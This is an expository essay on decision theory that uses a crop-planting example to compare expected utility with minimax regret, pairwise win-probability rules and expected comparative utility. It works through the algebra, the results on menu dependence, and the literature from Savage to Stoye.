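# Do regret-based and pairwise decision rules optimise what decision makers value?

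## Options, utility and regret: the basic ideas

Decision theory studies how to choose when the result depends on things the chooser does not know. Most of its rules score an option by how good its results are likely to be. Some rules instead compare an option with its alternatives, scoring it either by the regret it might cause or by how many of the alternatives it beats one-on-one. These comparative rules often pick the same option as the ordinary rules. When they pick a different one, it is worse by the chooser's own standards, unless the chooser cared about the comparison itself.

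### The crop table

A farmer with one field has to decide what to plant. The *options*, the things the farmer can choose, are maize, wheat and millet, and together they make up the *menu*. The harvest depends on whether the year is wet, dry or mild. These possibilities are the *states*, ways the world might be that the choice does not cause but that help determine each option's result. The three states are equally likely. Each entry in the table is a *utility*, a number for how good the result is by the farmer's own standards.

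| Crop | Wet year | Dry year | Mild year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maize | 30 | 0 | 9 |
| Wheat | 18 | 10 | 8 |
| Millet | 0 | 16 | 10 |

According to Thoma's *Decision Theory*, this layout became standard with the work of the American statistician Leonard Savage. *The Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1972) illustrates it with a cook who has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth, unbroken, that may be rotten. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away. If the cook also does not know whether one rotten egg would ruin the omelet, Savage splits each of the two states, good egg and rotten egg, according to whether a rotten egg would ruin an omelet, which makes four columns instead of two. Similarly, if the farmer is unsure what wheat yields in a wet year, adding columns for the possible yields keeps a single number in every cell.

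The numbers in the table are utilities, not tonnes or money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* explains that utilities are usually measured using lotteries. Suppose the farmer compares the wheat harvest of a wet year with a lottery between the best result in the table (30) and the worst (0). If the farmer is indifferent between the two when the lottery gives a 60% chance of the best result, the wheat harvest has a utility of 18, which is 60% of the way from 0 to 30. Someone who dreads a failed harvest would require a higher chance of the best result before accepting the lottery, so the middling harvests would get higher utilities. Because the utilities already reflect the farmer's caution, the riskiness of maize is not an objection to growing it.

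The zero and the unit of such a scale are arbitrary, as with temperature, but the relative sizes of the gaps matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* shows why ranking the results is not enough to choose between options. Suppose a walker who puts the chance of rain at 60% is deciding whether to take an umbrella. If being dry and unencumbered is worth 10, being dry but encumbered 5 and being wet 0, taking the umbrella is worth 5 on average and leaving it 4. If the values are instead 8, 4 and 2, the ranking of the results is the same, but leaving the umbrella is now better, by 4.4 to 4.

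Suppose the farmer could also plant a fourth crop, barley, with utilities 17, 9 and 8. A *dominated option* is one for which some other option does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. Barley is dominated because wheat does equally well in a mild year and better in the other two. A farmer who cares only about the harvest therefore has no reason to plant barley. None of the three original crops is dominated, so choosing among them requires a rule.

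### Three rules, three crops

The *expected utility* of an option is its average utility over the states, weighted by their probabilities. For an option *a*, with *p(s)* the probability of state *s* and *u(a, s)* the utility of *a* in that state,

EU(*a*) = Σ *p(s)* · *u(a, s)*.

The expected utility is (30 + 0 + 9)/3 = 13 for maize, 12 for wheat and about 8.67 for millet, so a farmer who maximises expected utility plants maize.

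*Regret* measures an option against the best that the menu offers in the same state. That best utility is the *benchmark*, and regret is the distance below it:

R(*a*, *s*) = max over *b* of *u(b, s)* − *u(a, s)*.

The benchmarks are 30 in a wet year, 16 in a dry one and 10 in a mild one, which gives these regrets:

| Crop | Wet year | Dry year | Mild year | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
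| Maize | 0 | 16 | 1 | 16 |
| Wheat | 12 | 6 | 2 | 12 |
| Millet | 30 | 0 | 0 | 30 |

*Minimax regret* is the rule that chooses the option whose largest regret in any state is smallest, which here is wheat. Minimising average regret would lead back to maize, because the option with the lowest average regret always has the highest average utility. Unlike utility, regret depends on which other options are available. Removing millet reduces wheat's regret in a dry year from 6 to 0, although the wheat grows just as well.

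Minimax regret differs from *maximin*, the rule of choosing the option whose worst result is least bad, though the two are easy to confuse and both lead to wheat in the crop table. Savage illustrated the difference with a ladder that its owner suspects may be defective. Replacing the ladder gives a utility of −1 whatever its condition, while using it gives 1 if it is sound and −10 if it is defective. The owner can also use a free test that is right 99 times in 100. If the ladder is defective, trusting the test gives −1.09 on average, slightly worse than the −1 from replacing it untested. A follower of maximin would therefore replace the ladder whatever the test showed, and would do so for any imperfect test. Savage thought this absurd. Minimax regret favours trusting the test, because the regret from doing so is at most 0.09, while the regret from throwing out a sound ladder is 2.

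The remaining rule is a *pairwise rule*, which compares options two at a time and chooses from the results. Millet does better than maize in dry years (16 against 0) and mild ones (10 against 9), and it does better than wheat in the same two kinds of year. Its *win probability*, the chance of doing better than a given rival by any margin, is therefore two thirds against each of them. A farmer who wants the crop that usually does better will plant millet, even though it has the lowest expected utility of the three and by far the largest possible regret.

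The rules disagree because they use different parts of the table. Minimax regret does not use probabilities. If only one year in ten were wet, and dry and mild years were equally likely, millet would have the highest expected utility (11.7, against 9.9 for wheat and 7.05 for maize), but the regrets would not change and wheat would still have the smallest maximum regret. Counting wins ignores how large each win is. If the utility of maize in a wet year rose from 30 to 300, with the three kinds of year equally likely again, the expected utility of maize would rise to 103, but millet would still win in two years out of three.

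### Why expected utility is the usual standard

Stefánsson's *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk* describes how economists use expected utility to explain, predict and prescribe choices when the chooser knows the probabilities or can reasonably act as if they were known. One argument for using it is that, over many independent seasons with the same odds, the average utility per season will very probably come close to the expected utility. Thirty years of maize should therefore bring a total of about 390, against 360 for wheat and 260 for millet. The *Normative Theories* entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the weaknesses of this argument. People make many important choices only once. The argument also needs each season's utility to count the same whatever happened in the others, and a farmer who would go bankrupt after one dry year cannot assume that. Even over many seasons,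 the average could still end up far from the expected utility, though this is very unlikely.

Most of the weight rests on two theorems, which start from a person's preferences and derive the averaging from them. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published theirs in 1944. It concerns lotteries with given probabilities and assumes four things about a person's preferences among them:

- Completeness: the person can compare any two lotteries.
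- Transitivity: someone who ranks A above B and B above C also ranks A above C.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, does not change which of the two the person prefers.

Anyone whose preferences meet these conditions ranks lotteries by expected utility. Those preferences determine the utility function except for its zero and its unit.

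Savage's theorem, from 1954, derives both a person's utilities and their probabilities for the states from their preferences among options like those in the crop table, so the probabilities need not be given in advance. Its central assumption is the sure-thing principle. If wheat and millet gave the same harvest in mild years, the size of that harvest should make no difference to the choice between them. Savage also assumed that a given result is equally desirable whichever state it occurs in, and that the person has preferences over every conceivable assignment of results to states. The last assumption is demanding, because those assignments include an option that brings bliss to everyone in every state, even states in which a meteor has wiped out the human race.

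Neither theorem settles the matter alone, since many people knowingly violate independence in certain well-known choices and see nothing wrong with doing so. How to judge a rival rule also depends on what the utilities are. On one view that Thoma describes, they measure something real, such as the strength of a desire. On another, they are only a convenient summary of preferences that are already coherent. A critic who takes the first view can object that a rule serves this real thing badly, while a critic who takes the second has to object that the rule makes a person's preferences conflict with one another.

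The phrase "where the chooser knows the probabilities" also matters. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, argues that public policymakers often know much less than that, because the available data, combined with assumptions weak enough to believe, tend to yield a range for the quantity of interest rather than a single figure. Minimax regret belongs to that setting. Bonanno (2021), in *Minimax regret with imperfect ex-post knowledge of the state*, credits the rule to a 1951 paper by Savage and describes it as a rule for people who cannot assign probabilities to the states. The farmer can assign them, but ignores them when using minimax regret. Savage himself later became less favourable to the idea, and in a preface dated 1971 he listed minimax rules among the "ill-founded" devices of the statistics of his day.

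### What the farmer might value

All this counts against wheat and millet only if the harvest is what the farmer wants, and the farmer might want something else.

The plainest case is a farmer who values good results. The utilities in the table measure exactly that, and the answer is maize.

Another farmer may value doing well relative to the alternatives. Suppose one neighbour grows maize, another grows wheat, and the farmer has an even bet with each of them that millet will do better this year. If only the bets matter, counting wins is the right method and millet is the right crop. Or suppose the farmer manages the field for an owner who will compare the harvest with the best crop for that year's weather and accept a shortfall of up to 12, but no more. Then wheat is the only safe choice. In both cases, the farmer's goal depends on how the chosen crop compares with others, so a rule that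 seemed indirect before now serves that goal directly.

A third farmer may want to avoid *felt regret*, the emotion, which is different from regret as a calculated difference. Savage saw the danger of confusing the two. He called the calculated difference "loss" because the word "regret" seemed to him "charged with emotion" and might suggest that the person always finds out about it. In the crop table, wheat has the smallest maximum regret, but it is never the best crop in any kind of year, so a farmer who plants it is certain to see a year in which another crop would have done better. A farmer who plants millet has nothing to regret in two years out of three. If every miss hurts equally, minimax regret therefore selects the worst available crop for this farmer.

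Felt regret also depends on what people learn afterwards. Bonanno assumes that people feel it only when they know that another option would have turned out better, and works through a choice among three actions with these payoffs:

| Action | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $10 | $10 | $2 |
| B | $1 | $30 | $1 |
| C | $4 | $18 | $7 |

If the chooser will learn the state, the largest regrets are 20 for A, 9 for B and 12 for C, so B is the minimax regret choice. If the chooser will see only the money, a payment of $10 from A could mean state 1, where A was the best choice, or state 2, where B would have paid $20 more. The chooser can't tell which, and so has nothing definite to regret. The largest regret from A falls to 5, and A becomes the minimax regret choice. This doesn't happen in the crop example, because each crop gives a different harvest in each kind of year,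 so the farmer can work out the state from the harvest.

One way to account for feelings and rivalries is to include them in the utilities. Thoma reports a rule from the philosopher James Joyce that the description of a result should include anything that would change how much the person wants it. "A wheat harvest, in a year when maize would have done far better" could then count as a result of its own. This is legitimate where the feeling is real, but if results are divided finely enough, almost any pattern of choice can be made to look consistent, and the theory then rules out very little.

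A *proxy* is a quantity that someone optimises in place of the one they value. *Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a proxy tends to become a worse guide to the valued quantity once people optimise for it. For a farmer who wants good harvests, the largest regret and the number of winning years are both proxies. The question is when rules based on such proxies lead to the option the decision maker values most, how much value the decision maker loses when they don't, and whether Goodhart's law explains the difference.

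## When minimising regret is the same as maximising utility

One line of algebra proves that the option with the lowest average regret always has the highest expected utility. The average, weighted by the probabilities of the states, is the option's *expected regret*:

ER(*a*) = Σ *p(s)* · [max over *b* of *u(b, s)* − *u(a, s)*].

Splitting the sum in two gives

ER(*a*) = Σ *p(s)* · [max over *b* of *u(b, s)*] − EU(*a*).

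The first term is the average of the best result in each state. It does not depend on *a*, so it is the same for every option on the menu. Expected regret is therefore a constant minus expected utility, and the option with the lowest expected regret has the highest expected utility.

In the crop table the best harvests are 30, 16 and 10, which average 18.67.

| Crop | Expected utility | Expected regret | Sum |
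|---|---|---|---|
| Maize | 13 | 5.67 | 18.67 |
| Wheat | 12 | 6.67 | 18.67 |
| Millet | 8.67 | 10 | 18.67 |

The two measures agree on the gaps as well as the order: wheat is worse than maize by exactly 1 on either.

Averaging also removes the menu's effect on the ranking. Suppose the farmer could also plant sorghum, with utilities of 0, 22 and 0. The best result in a dry year rises from 16 to 22, which adds 6 to the dry-year regret of each original crop and 2 to its expected regret. Expected regret is now 7.67 for maize, 8.67 for wheat and 12 for millet, so their order is unchanged. Minimising expected regret thus satisfies *menu independence*, known in the literature as "independence of irrelevant alternatives", which requires that adding or removing an unchosen option should not change the choice among the rest.

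Expected regret always gives the same ranking as expected utility, but its size is also useful. A farmer with a perfect forecast would plant maize before wet years and millet before the others, and would average 18.67. Without the forecast, the best available average is 13. The difference, 5.67, is the expected regret of maize and the most that any forecast could be worth. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* calls this the expected value of perfect information and treats it as an upper bound on the gains from new research.

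Health economists use expected regret under the name "expected loss". Wolff, Qendri and colleagues (2022), in *Methods for Communicating the Impact of Parameter Uncertainty*, applied it to a published model of 37 strategies for breast cancer screening. Each run of the model draws its own values for the uncertain inputs, so a run corresponds to a state. For each run, they measured how far each strategy's net benefit (the health gain converted into money, minus the cost) fell short of the best strategy's, then averaged these shortfalls across runs. In one comparison the second-best strategy was at most €250 behind. A plot of the plain net benefits gave similar information but was unreadable, because the curves rose so steeply with the price put on health that the small gaps between strategies could not be seen. Subtracting a common benchmark removes much of that shared rise and leaves the gaps.

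### Any shared benchmark will do

The algebra also works with benchmarks other than the best result. Wedgwood (2013), in *Gandalf’s solution to the Newcomb problem*, also considers measuring each option by how far it exceeds the worst result in the same state, which he calls "relief". The worst harvests in the crop table are 0, 0 and 8, so the average relief is 10.33 for maize, 9.33 for wheat and 6 for millet. The order of the crops and the gaps between them are again the same as for expected utility.

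The title refers to a scene in Tolkien in which Gandalf tells Frodo that we do not choose our times, only what to do with them. Wedgwood takes this as a principle of choice. The chooser cannot control whether the actual state is good or bad, so only the differences between options within each state should matter. Expected utility already satisfies this principle if it uses the same probabilities for every option. If every wet year brought a subsidy worth 50 whatever the farmer had planted, each crop's expected utility would rise by 16.67 and maize would still rank first. Subtracting a benchmark within each state also changes every crop's expected utility by the same amount, so the ranking stays the same.

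### Comparing options directly

Pairwise rules do without a benchmark, and many of them fit one formula. Option *a* beats option *b* when

Σ *p(s)* · *f*(*u(a, s)* − *u(b, s)*) > 0, where *f*(−*x*) = −*f*(*x*).

The function *f* sets how much an advantage of a given size counts. The condition on *f* means that an advantage of *a* over *b* counts exactly as much for *a* as against *b*, so two options can never beat each other.

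If *f* is linear, the sum is EU(*a*) − EU(*b*) times a constant, and the rule is expected utility. If *f* keeps only the sign, counting every advantage as 1 and every disadvantage as −1, *a* beats *b* when *a* has the higher win probability. If *f* grows faster than linearly, so that one large difference counts for more than several small ones with the same total, the formula gives *regret theory*. The crop table shows all three, with the squared difference, keeping its original sign, as an example of regret theory.

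| Comparison | Differences (wet, dry, mild) | Linear | Sign only | Signed square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maize against wheat | 12, −10, −(−1) = 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 15 |
| Maize against millet | 30, −16, −1 | 4.33 | −0.33 | 214.33 |
| Wheat against millet | 18, −6, −2 | 3.33 | −0.33 | 94.67 |

Squaring agrees with expected utility here, but it doesn't always. If one crop did better than another by 6 in wet years and worse by 4 in each of the other two kinds of year, the differences would add up to −2, so expected utility would favour the second crop. Their signed squares would add up to 4, so squaring would favour the first.

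The linear column is the only one in which the advantages add up: maize's advantage over wheat (1) plus wheat's over millet (3.33) equals maize's over millet (4.33). That is why a single score for each crop can replace the whole set of comparisons. With other functions the advantages need not add up, and the comparisons can even form a cycle, in which one option beats a second, the second beats a third, and the third beats the first.

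The linear pairwise rule can also rank some options that separate scores cannot. Robert (2025), in *The Principles of Rational Choice*, describes a version of it, the philosopher Mark Colyvan's relative expectation theory, which gives sensible answers in some problems with infinitely many states. In the St Petersburg game, a coin is tossed until it lands heads and the prize doubles with each toss, so the expected utility is infinite. A second game that pays 1 more on every sequence of tosses also has infinite expected utility, so separate scores cannot rank the two. The pairwise rule prefers the second game because the difference between them is 1 in every state. With finitely many states, and probabilities that do not depend on the choice, Colyvan's rule and expected utility always agree.

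### What the agreement needs

The identity between least expected regret and greatest expected utility rests on four conditions:

- **Averaging over the states.** Minimax regret does not average, and it picks wheat.
- **Linear regret.** Averaging the squares of the regrets also picks wheat, with 61.3 against 85.7 for maize and 300 for millet.
- **One benchmark for all options.** Otherwise the benchmark's average differs from option to option and does not cancel.
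- **Probabilities that do not depend on the choice.** If the fact that a farmer had planted maize made a wet year more likely, the average best harvest would be different for each crop, and again would not cancel.

The rules below drop these four conditions one by one. One of the conditions is a shared benchmark, and even a very small change to it is enough to break the agreement between minimising regret and maximising utility.

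### A separate benchmark for each option

In *Expected comparative utility theory*, Robert (2023) proposes a rule that measures each option against the best of the *others* in each state and then averages the differences. When an option is not the best in a state, its score is its regret with a minus sign. When it is the best, its regret is zero, but its score is its lead over the runner-up. The other three conditions still apply. In particular, Robert limits the rule to problems in which the probabilities of the states don't depend on the choice.

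With two options, each is the benchmark for the other, and the theory agrees with expected utility. It also picks maize in the crop table. But it can depart from expected utility when one option has a near-copy. Suppose two states are equally likely and the menu contains P, a slightly worse version of P called P′, and a quite different option Q.

| Option | State 1 | State 2 | Expected utility | Best of the others | Score |
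|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 0 | 5 | 9, 8 (average 8.5) | −3.5 |
| P′ | 9 | 0 | 4.5 | 10, 8 (average 9) | −4.5 |
| Q | 0 | 8 | 4 | 10, 0 (average 5) | −1 |

The theory chooses Q, although P has the higher expected utility. Without P′, P would score 1 and Q would score −1, so the theory would choose P. Adding P′, a dominated option, reverses the decision. It leaves Q's score unchanged but lowers P's by 4.5, because P is now compared with 9 in the first state instead of 0. On average, P is compared with 8.5 and Q with only 5.

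The score that the theory maximises can be rewritten as an option's expected utility plus a bonus, minus the same constant as before. The bonus is the option's average lead over the runner-up in the states where it is best. P has a higher expected utility than Q, but P′ takes away most of P's bonus, while Q keeps a bonus of 4.

Choosing Q gives up a fifth of the available expected utility, and the loss can be larger. If Q's good result were 5.6 instead of 8, someone following the theory would still choose Q, with an expected utility of 2.8 when 5 was available. If no utility in the table is below zero, the loss cannot exceed half of the available expected utility, because an option's bonus can then never exceed its expected utility.

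### The case for crediting the lead

Robert's argument for the bonus begins with choices under certainty. Suppose an option is worth 100 and its two alternatives are worth −100 each. Giving it up would lose 200. If the alternatives were worth 99 each, giving it up would lose only 1. Robert concludes that the option is more worth choosing in the first case, whereas ordinary regret gives it zero in both. Robert quotes a similar complaint from Wedgwood, that under regret minimisation inferior options are "marked down" for falling short but the best ones are not "marked up" for their lead. Robert then applies the principle taken from Gandalf, scoring the options in each state as if the chooser were certain to be in it, and averages the results.

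Under certainty, the bonus doesn't change the choice, because the best option scores at least zero and every worse option scores below zero. The bonus matters only when the theory adds up scores from different states, and there it measures the wrong thing. An option's lead is what the chooser would lose if that option disappeared from the menu. A farmer with two nearly identical bags of maize seed would lose little if someone stole one, but that is no reason to think less of planting maize. Similarly, P leads by only 1 in the first state because P′ could replace it, but someone who chooses Q gets neither the 10 nor the 9.

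The philosopher Paul Bartha raised this objection with Robert using an example of two buttons. One of them could be pressed with either of two fingers, with slightly different results. Robert replied that a proper description of the options would split both buttons by finger. Each then has a copy, and the theory gives the same answer as before the split. Bartha answered with a case in which only one option has a copy. An assassin must choose between poison, with utilities 12, 6 and 6 in three equally likely venues, and a dagger, with utilities 3, 12 and 12. The theory recommends the dagger. The assassin then notices a second, more awkward dagger in the bag, with utilities 3, 11 and 12, and the theory now recommends the poison.

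Robert grants that this is counterintuitive but defends it, arguing that the option most worth choosing can differ from the one it is rational to prefer. Robert also accepts expected utility as the correct measure of rational preference. On this theory, then, the assassin prefers the first dagger but should leave it in the bag, so the rule can fail to pick what the decision maker values most.

Robert also considers the worry that people could steer a decision by inventing extra options, and suggests ignoring outcomes with extremely small probabilities. That would block some manipulation, but not this kind, because P′ yields 9 with probability one half and each venue in Bartha's example has probability one third.

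Disagreement can also arise without near-copies, because the bonus counts against compromises. In one of Robert's examples, Alice is going for a walk, with sun and rain equally likely. A poncho and boots are worth 2 in sun and 10 in rain, while taking no rain gear is worth 10 in sun and 2 in rain. An umbrella and boots are worth 5 in sun and 8 in rain. This option has the highest expected utility, 6.5 against 6 for either extreme, but it earns no bonus because it is not the best choice in either sun or rain. If the menu also includes two other compromises, one worth 6 in both sun and rain and the other worth 8 in sun and 4 in rain, then under the theory Alice should choose one of the extremes.

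The same example undermines Robert's argument from the long run. The argument relies on a conjecture, which Robert does not prove, that the theory and expected utility always agree over long series of identical, independent choices. Repeating Alice's walk refutes this conjecture. Over a thousand walks, the umbrella and boots would bring a total utility of about 6,500, while following the theory would bring about 6,000. Robert holds that the total to maximise is comparative utility, and by that count the theory does better, at about −3,000 against −3,500. But this count includes the bonus for leads, which the argument was meant to support.

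## Minimax regret: what it guarantees and how the menu affects it

Minimax regret, Savage's 1951 rule for choosing without trusted probabilities, judges each option only by its largest regret, however unlikely the state in which that regret occurs. Its older rival, maximin, comes from the statistician Abraham Wald. Manski (2019), in *Econometrics for Decision Making*, quotes Wald's view that maximin seemed a reasonable solution when the probabilities do not exist or the experimenter does not know them.

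Maximin guarantees a minimum utility, which for wheat is 8. Minimax regret limits how far the result can fall short of the best crop for that year's weather, and for wheat this shortfall is never more than 12. If the best available utility were the same in every state, the two rules would always agree. They can disagree when one state is better or worse for every option at once. For example, if the government pays drought relief worth 20 in dry years, whatever the farmer has planted, the worst results become 9 for maize, 8 for wheat and 0 for millet, so maximin switches from wheat to maize. The regrets do not change, so the minimax regret choice stays the same.

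Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, say infrastructure planners like regret partly because, under maximin, unrelated costs can determine a decision. A maximin planner deciding how much electricity generation to build would have to include the cost of a national hydrogen network in the scenarios where one exists, and that cost could determine how much generation to build.

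### The limit on the loss

Let *R* be the largest regret of option *a*. For any rival *b* and any probabilities,

EU(*b*) − EU(*a*) = Σ *p(s)* · [*u(b, s)* − *u(a, s)*] ≤ Σ *p(s)* · R(*a*, *s*) ≤ *R*.

The first inequality holds because no rival does better than the benchmark in any state, and the second because an average cannot exceed the largest number in it. So an option whose largest regret is *R* has an expected utility at most *R* below the best available, whatever the true probabilities are. The loss equals *R* if the state with the largest regret is certain to occur. Minimax regret therefore picks the option with the smallest worst-case loss of expected utility.

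Wheat's maximum regret is 12, compared with 16 for maize and 30 for millet. If the three kinds of year are equally likely, wheat's expected payoff is 1 less than the best crop's. If only one year in ten is wet and the other two kinds are equally likely, millet is the best crop, and wheat's expected payoff is 1.8 less than millet's. The shortfall reaches 12 only if a wet year is certain.

A farmer who knows something about the probabilities can do better than guard against that case. Manski describes a hybrid rule that picks the option with the smallest maximum expected regret across all the sets of probabilities the chooser finds credible. Suppose the farmer is confident that each kind of year has a probability of at least 0.3. The maximum expected regret is then 6.7 for maize and 7.2 for wheat, so the rule picks maize. If the farmer is confident only that each probability is at least 0.2,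 the figures are 9.8 for maize and 8.8 for wheat, so it picks wheat.

Another version of the hybrid measures the shortfall from the option with the highest expected utility under each set of probabilities, rather than from the best result in each state. With a minimum of 0.2, the largest shortfall is 3.8 for maize and 5.4 for wheat, so this version picks maize where the other picked wheat. The two versions make the same choice when the farmer knows nothing about the probabilities, and each gives the same choice as expected utility when the farmer knows them exactly.

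### Randomising, and the least favourable prior

The farmer can get a better guarantee by leaving part of the choice to chance. Suppose a random draw selects wheat with probability 8/11 and maize with probability 3/11. The average regret is then 96/11, or about 8.73, in both wet and dry years, and 1.73 in mild years. The largest regret has fallen from 12 to 8.73. (Planting 8/11 of the field with wheat would have the same effect only if the utilities of the two part-harvests simply added up.)

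No other plan has a lower maximum regret, which can be proved by assigning probabilities to the states. Suppose wet years have probability 5/11, dry years 6/11 and mild years zero. The best harvest in each state then gives an expected utility of 22.36, compared with 13.64 for maize or wheat and 8.73 for millet. Every plan, randomised or not, therefore has an expected regret of at least 8.73, so its regret must be at least that large in some state.

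Statisticians call these probabilities the *least favourable prior*. A prior is a set of probabilities held before seeing evidence, and this one makes the smallest achievable expected regret as large as possible. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (Lim and Park, 2026) explains it through an imaginary game in which the chooser picks a plan to keep regret low and an opponent, "Nature", picks the probabilities to raise it. In equilibrium, the chooser's plan maximises expected utility under Nature's probabilities.

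With randomising allowed, then, a follower of minimax regret acts like someone who maximises expected utility, but with probabilities that come from the gaps in the table rather than from evidence about the weather. A farmer who believes that a third of years are mild still acts as if mild years never happened. Maize and wheat have the same expected utility under these probabilities, so any mixture of the two maximises it, and the farmer chooses the shares that make regret equal in wet and dry years.

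Anderson and Zachary show that when a planner chooses *n* quantities from a continuous range, and the costs have a suitable shape, at most *n* + 1 scenarios determine the minimax regret answer. The farmer choosing a mixture of maize and wheat has one quantity to set, the share of wheat, and two scenarios determine the mixture. Planners often adopt the rule to avoid assigning arbitrary probabilities, but their answer may then depend on an equally arbitrary choice of two or three scenarios.

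Without randomising, there may be no probabilities at all that would justify the choice. Anderson and Zachary give an example with these costs, which are also the regrets:

| Decision | Scenario A | Scenario B | Scenario C | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| y | 0 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| z | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Minimax regret picks x. Yet choosing between y and z by coin toss costs 2.5, 2.5 and 1 on average in the three scenarios, which is less than x costs in each. Whatever the probabilities of the scenarios, at least one of y and z has a lower expected cost than x. A planner who can toss a coin and cares about average cost within each scenario has no reason to choose x.

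### Taking millet off the menu

Suppose the seed merchant runs out of millet. The rule had not chosen it anyway. The benchmarks fall to 10 in dry years and 9 in mild ones, which gives these regrets:

| Crop | Wet year | Dry year | Mild year | Largest regret | Largest regret with millet on the menu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maize | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 16 |
| Wheat | 12 | 0 | 1 | 12 | 12 |

The rule now picks maize. Millet had raised the dry-year benchmark by 6, which added 6 to the dry-year regret of both maize and wheat. Averaging would have counted this increase equally against both crops, but minimax regret counted it only against maize, because maize has its largest regret in dry years and wheat has its largest in wet years.

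Maize also wins if the farmer chooses only between maize and millet, with a maximum regret of 16 against 30. It therefore beats each of the other crops in a two-way choice but loses when all three are available. Randomising makes the effect of removing millet gradual but does not eliminate it, since the probability of planting wheat still falls from 8/11 to 5/11.

Adding an option can do more harm than omitting one. Anderson and Zachary prove that if an option is the sole best in some scenario, adding the right alternative can make it the minimax regret choice. Suppose the merchant offers chickpeas, with a utility of 50 in dry years and −10 in the others because the seed is expensive. The largest regrets are now 50 for maize, 40 for wheat, 34 for millet and 40 for chickpeas, so millet becomes the minimax regret choice. If each kind of year is equally likely, millet's expected utility is 4.33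 lower than maize's, a loss of a third of the available expected utility.

Any of the three crops can be the minimax regret choice, depending on whether the menu includes something the farmer will not plant. The limit on the loss still holds, but it is now much weaker. It is 34, because the farmer would do better by that much with chickpeas in a dry year.

This matters in practice because people with a stake in the decision may also supply the options. Britain's National Grid used minimax regret, which it called "least worst regret", in its yearly assessment of which network projects to start. Anderson and Zachary warn that when a planner chooses among projects from several firms, an artificial option could steer the result. They find that their method of manipulation still works when regret is measured from the mean result in each scenario instead of the best, but not when it is measured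 from the median, which one extreme option barely changes.

Splitting a decision into parts can also change the answer. In another of their examples, a project costs 3 in scenario A and nothing in scenario B, while doing without it costs nothing in A and 4 in B. Minimax regret favours building a single project, because the largest regret is 3 with it and 4 without it. With two such projects whose costs add up, the largest regret is 8 for building neither, 6 for building both and 4 for building just one. A planner following the rule will therefore build both projects if they are considered separately, but only one if they are considered together.

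### The dispute over menu independence

The statistician Herman Chernoff raised the menu objection to minimax regret in 1954. In his abstract example, the rule selects the third of four strategies, but selects the second if the fourth is unavailable. He called the objection "very serious" because he felt that an undesirable strategy should have no influence on the choice among the rest. Manski points out that Chernoff relied only on his own sense of what is reasonable and did not say why others should share it.

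The objection to minimax regret would be strong if some other rule for choosing without probabilities avoided all such oddities. *Games Against Nature* (1951), by the mathematician John Milnor, systematically compares rules by the requirements they satisfy. Three requirements from this literature show how difficult it is to avoid every oddity.

| Requirement | A rule that breaks it |
|---|---|
| A bonus paid in one state, whatever the choice, should not change the choice | Maximin |
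| Splitting a state into two identical ones should not change the choice | Treating all states as equally likely |
| A new option should not change the choice, unless the new option is itself chosen | Minimax regret |

TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010) match the first and third requirements to these rules. The drought relief payment is a case of the first. The second comes from Denœux's *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2019), which splits one economic scenario into versions with and without life on Mars. Splitting dry years in the crop table the same way gives four states. If the farmer treats them as equally likely, maize averages 9.75, wheat 11.5 and millet 10.5, so wheat replaces maize because of a distinction irrelevant to farming.

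Keeping menu independence also has a drawback. Denœux reports a theorem by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Leonid Hurwicz about choice in complete ignorance of the probabilities. They required menu independence, indifference to duplicate states and to labels, and respect for dominance. Given some technical conditions, a rule that meets all these requirements can depend only on each option's best and worst results. Nordbrock (1974), in *A Rational Decision Criterion, the Iterated Minimax Regret Criterion*, lists eight desirable properties that no common rule satisfies together. An iterated form of minimax regret satisfies them, but only in decision problems that meet certain conditions.

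Anderson and Zachary prove that a regret-based rule's ranking of two options can change when a third option changes, unless the rule is equivalent to expected utility for some set of probabilities. Their proof covers any rule that combines an option's regrets using a continuous function that never falls when a regret rises, and picks the option with the lowest result.

The idea of the proof is that a third option can raise the benchmark in one state, which adds the same amount to the regrets of both the others. If this never changes how those two are ranked, only the differences between their regrets can matter, so the function has to be a weighted sum, with weights that act as probabilities. Any regret-based rule that does more than take a weighted average of regrets can therefore change its ranking of two options when a third is added.

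Later work replaced menu independence with a weaker condition. Takashi Hayashi published axioms for regret-based choice in 2008, and *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences* (Stoye, 2011) brought several such systems of axioms into one framework. A *choice correspondence* records what a person would choose from each possible menu. Regret theory needs it because no single ranking of the options can describe choices that vary with the menu.

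Stoye's replacement axiom, *independence of never strictly optimal alternatives*, says that adding an option must not change the choice among the existing ones if, in every state, some existing option is at least as good as the new one. Barley meets this condition because wheat dominates it, and adding barley leaves every benchmark unchanged. Millet does not meet it, because it is the best crop in dry and mild years, so the axiom allows adding it to change that choice.

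The other axioms include a form of von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence, applied to whole menus, and an aversion to unknown probabilities. The second means that if two options are both acceptable, a random mixture of them is too. Stoye also infers that a regret minimiser whose choices vary with the menu has not settled on one set of probabilities.

These results show exactly what a follower of the rule accepts, but not that anyone ought to accept it. Someone who shares Chernoff's reaction will reject the replacement axiom when an unchosen option is the best in some state, which is the only kind of case in dispute.

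A more direct defence of the rule draws on the economist Amartya Sen, who argued in 1993 that axioms of this sort cannot judge a rule by themselves and that the context of the choice matters. His argument shows that menu independence is not a universal law, but it does not justify the switch from maize to wheat in this case. A menu should sometimes affect the choice. If the merchant stocks millet only when forecasters expect a drought, seeing it on the shelf is a reason to plant for dry weather. Or the farmer may answer to an owner who will compare the harvest with everything that was for sale. But the first case changes the probabilities, and the second changes what the farmer values. In the crop table both are fixed, and adding millet still changes the choice.

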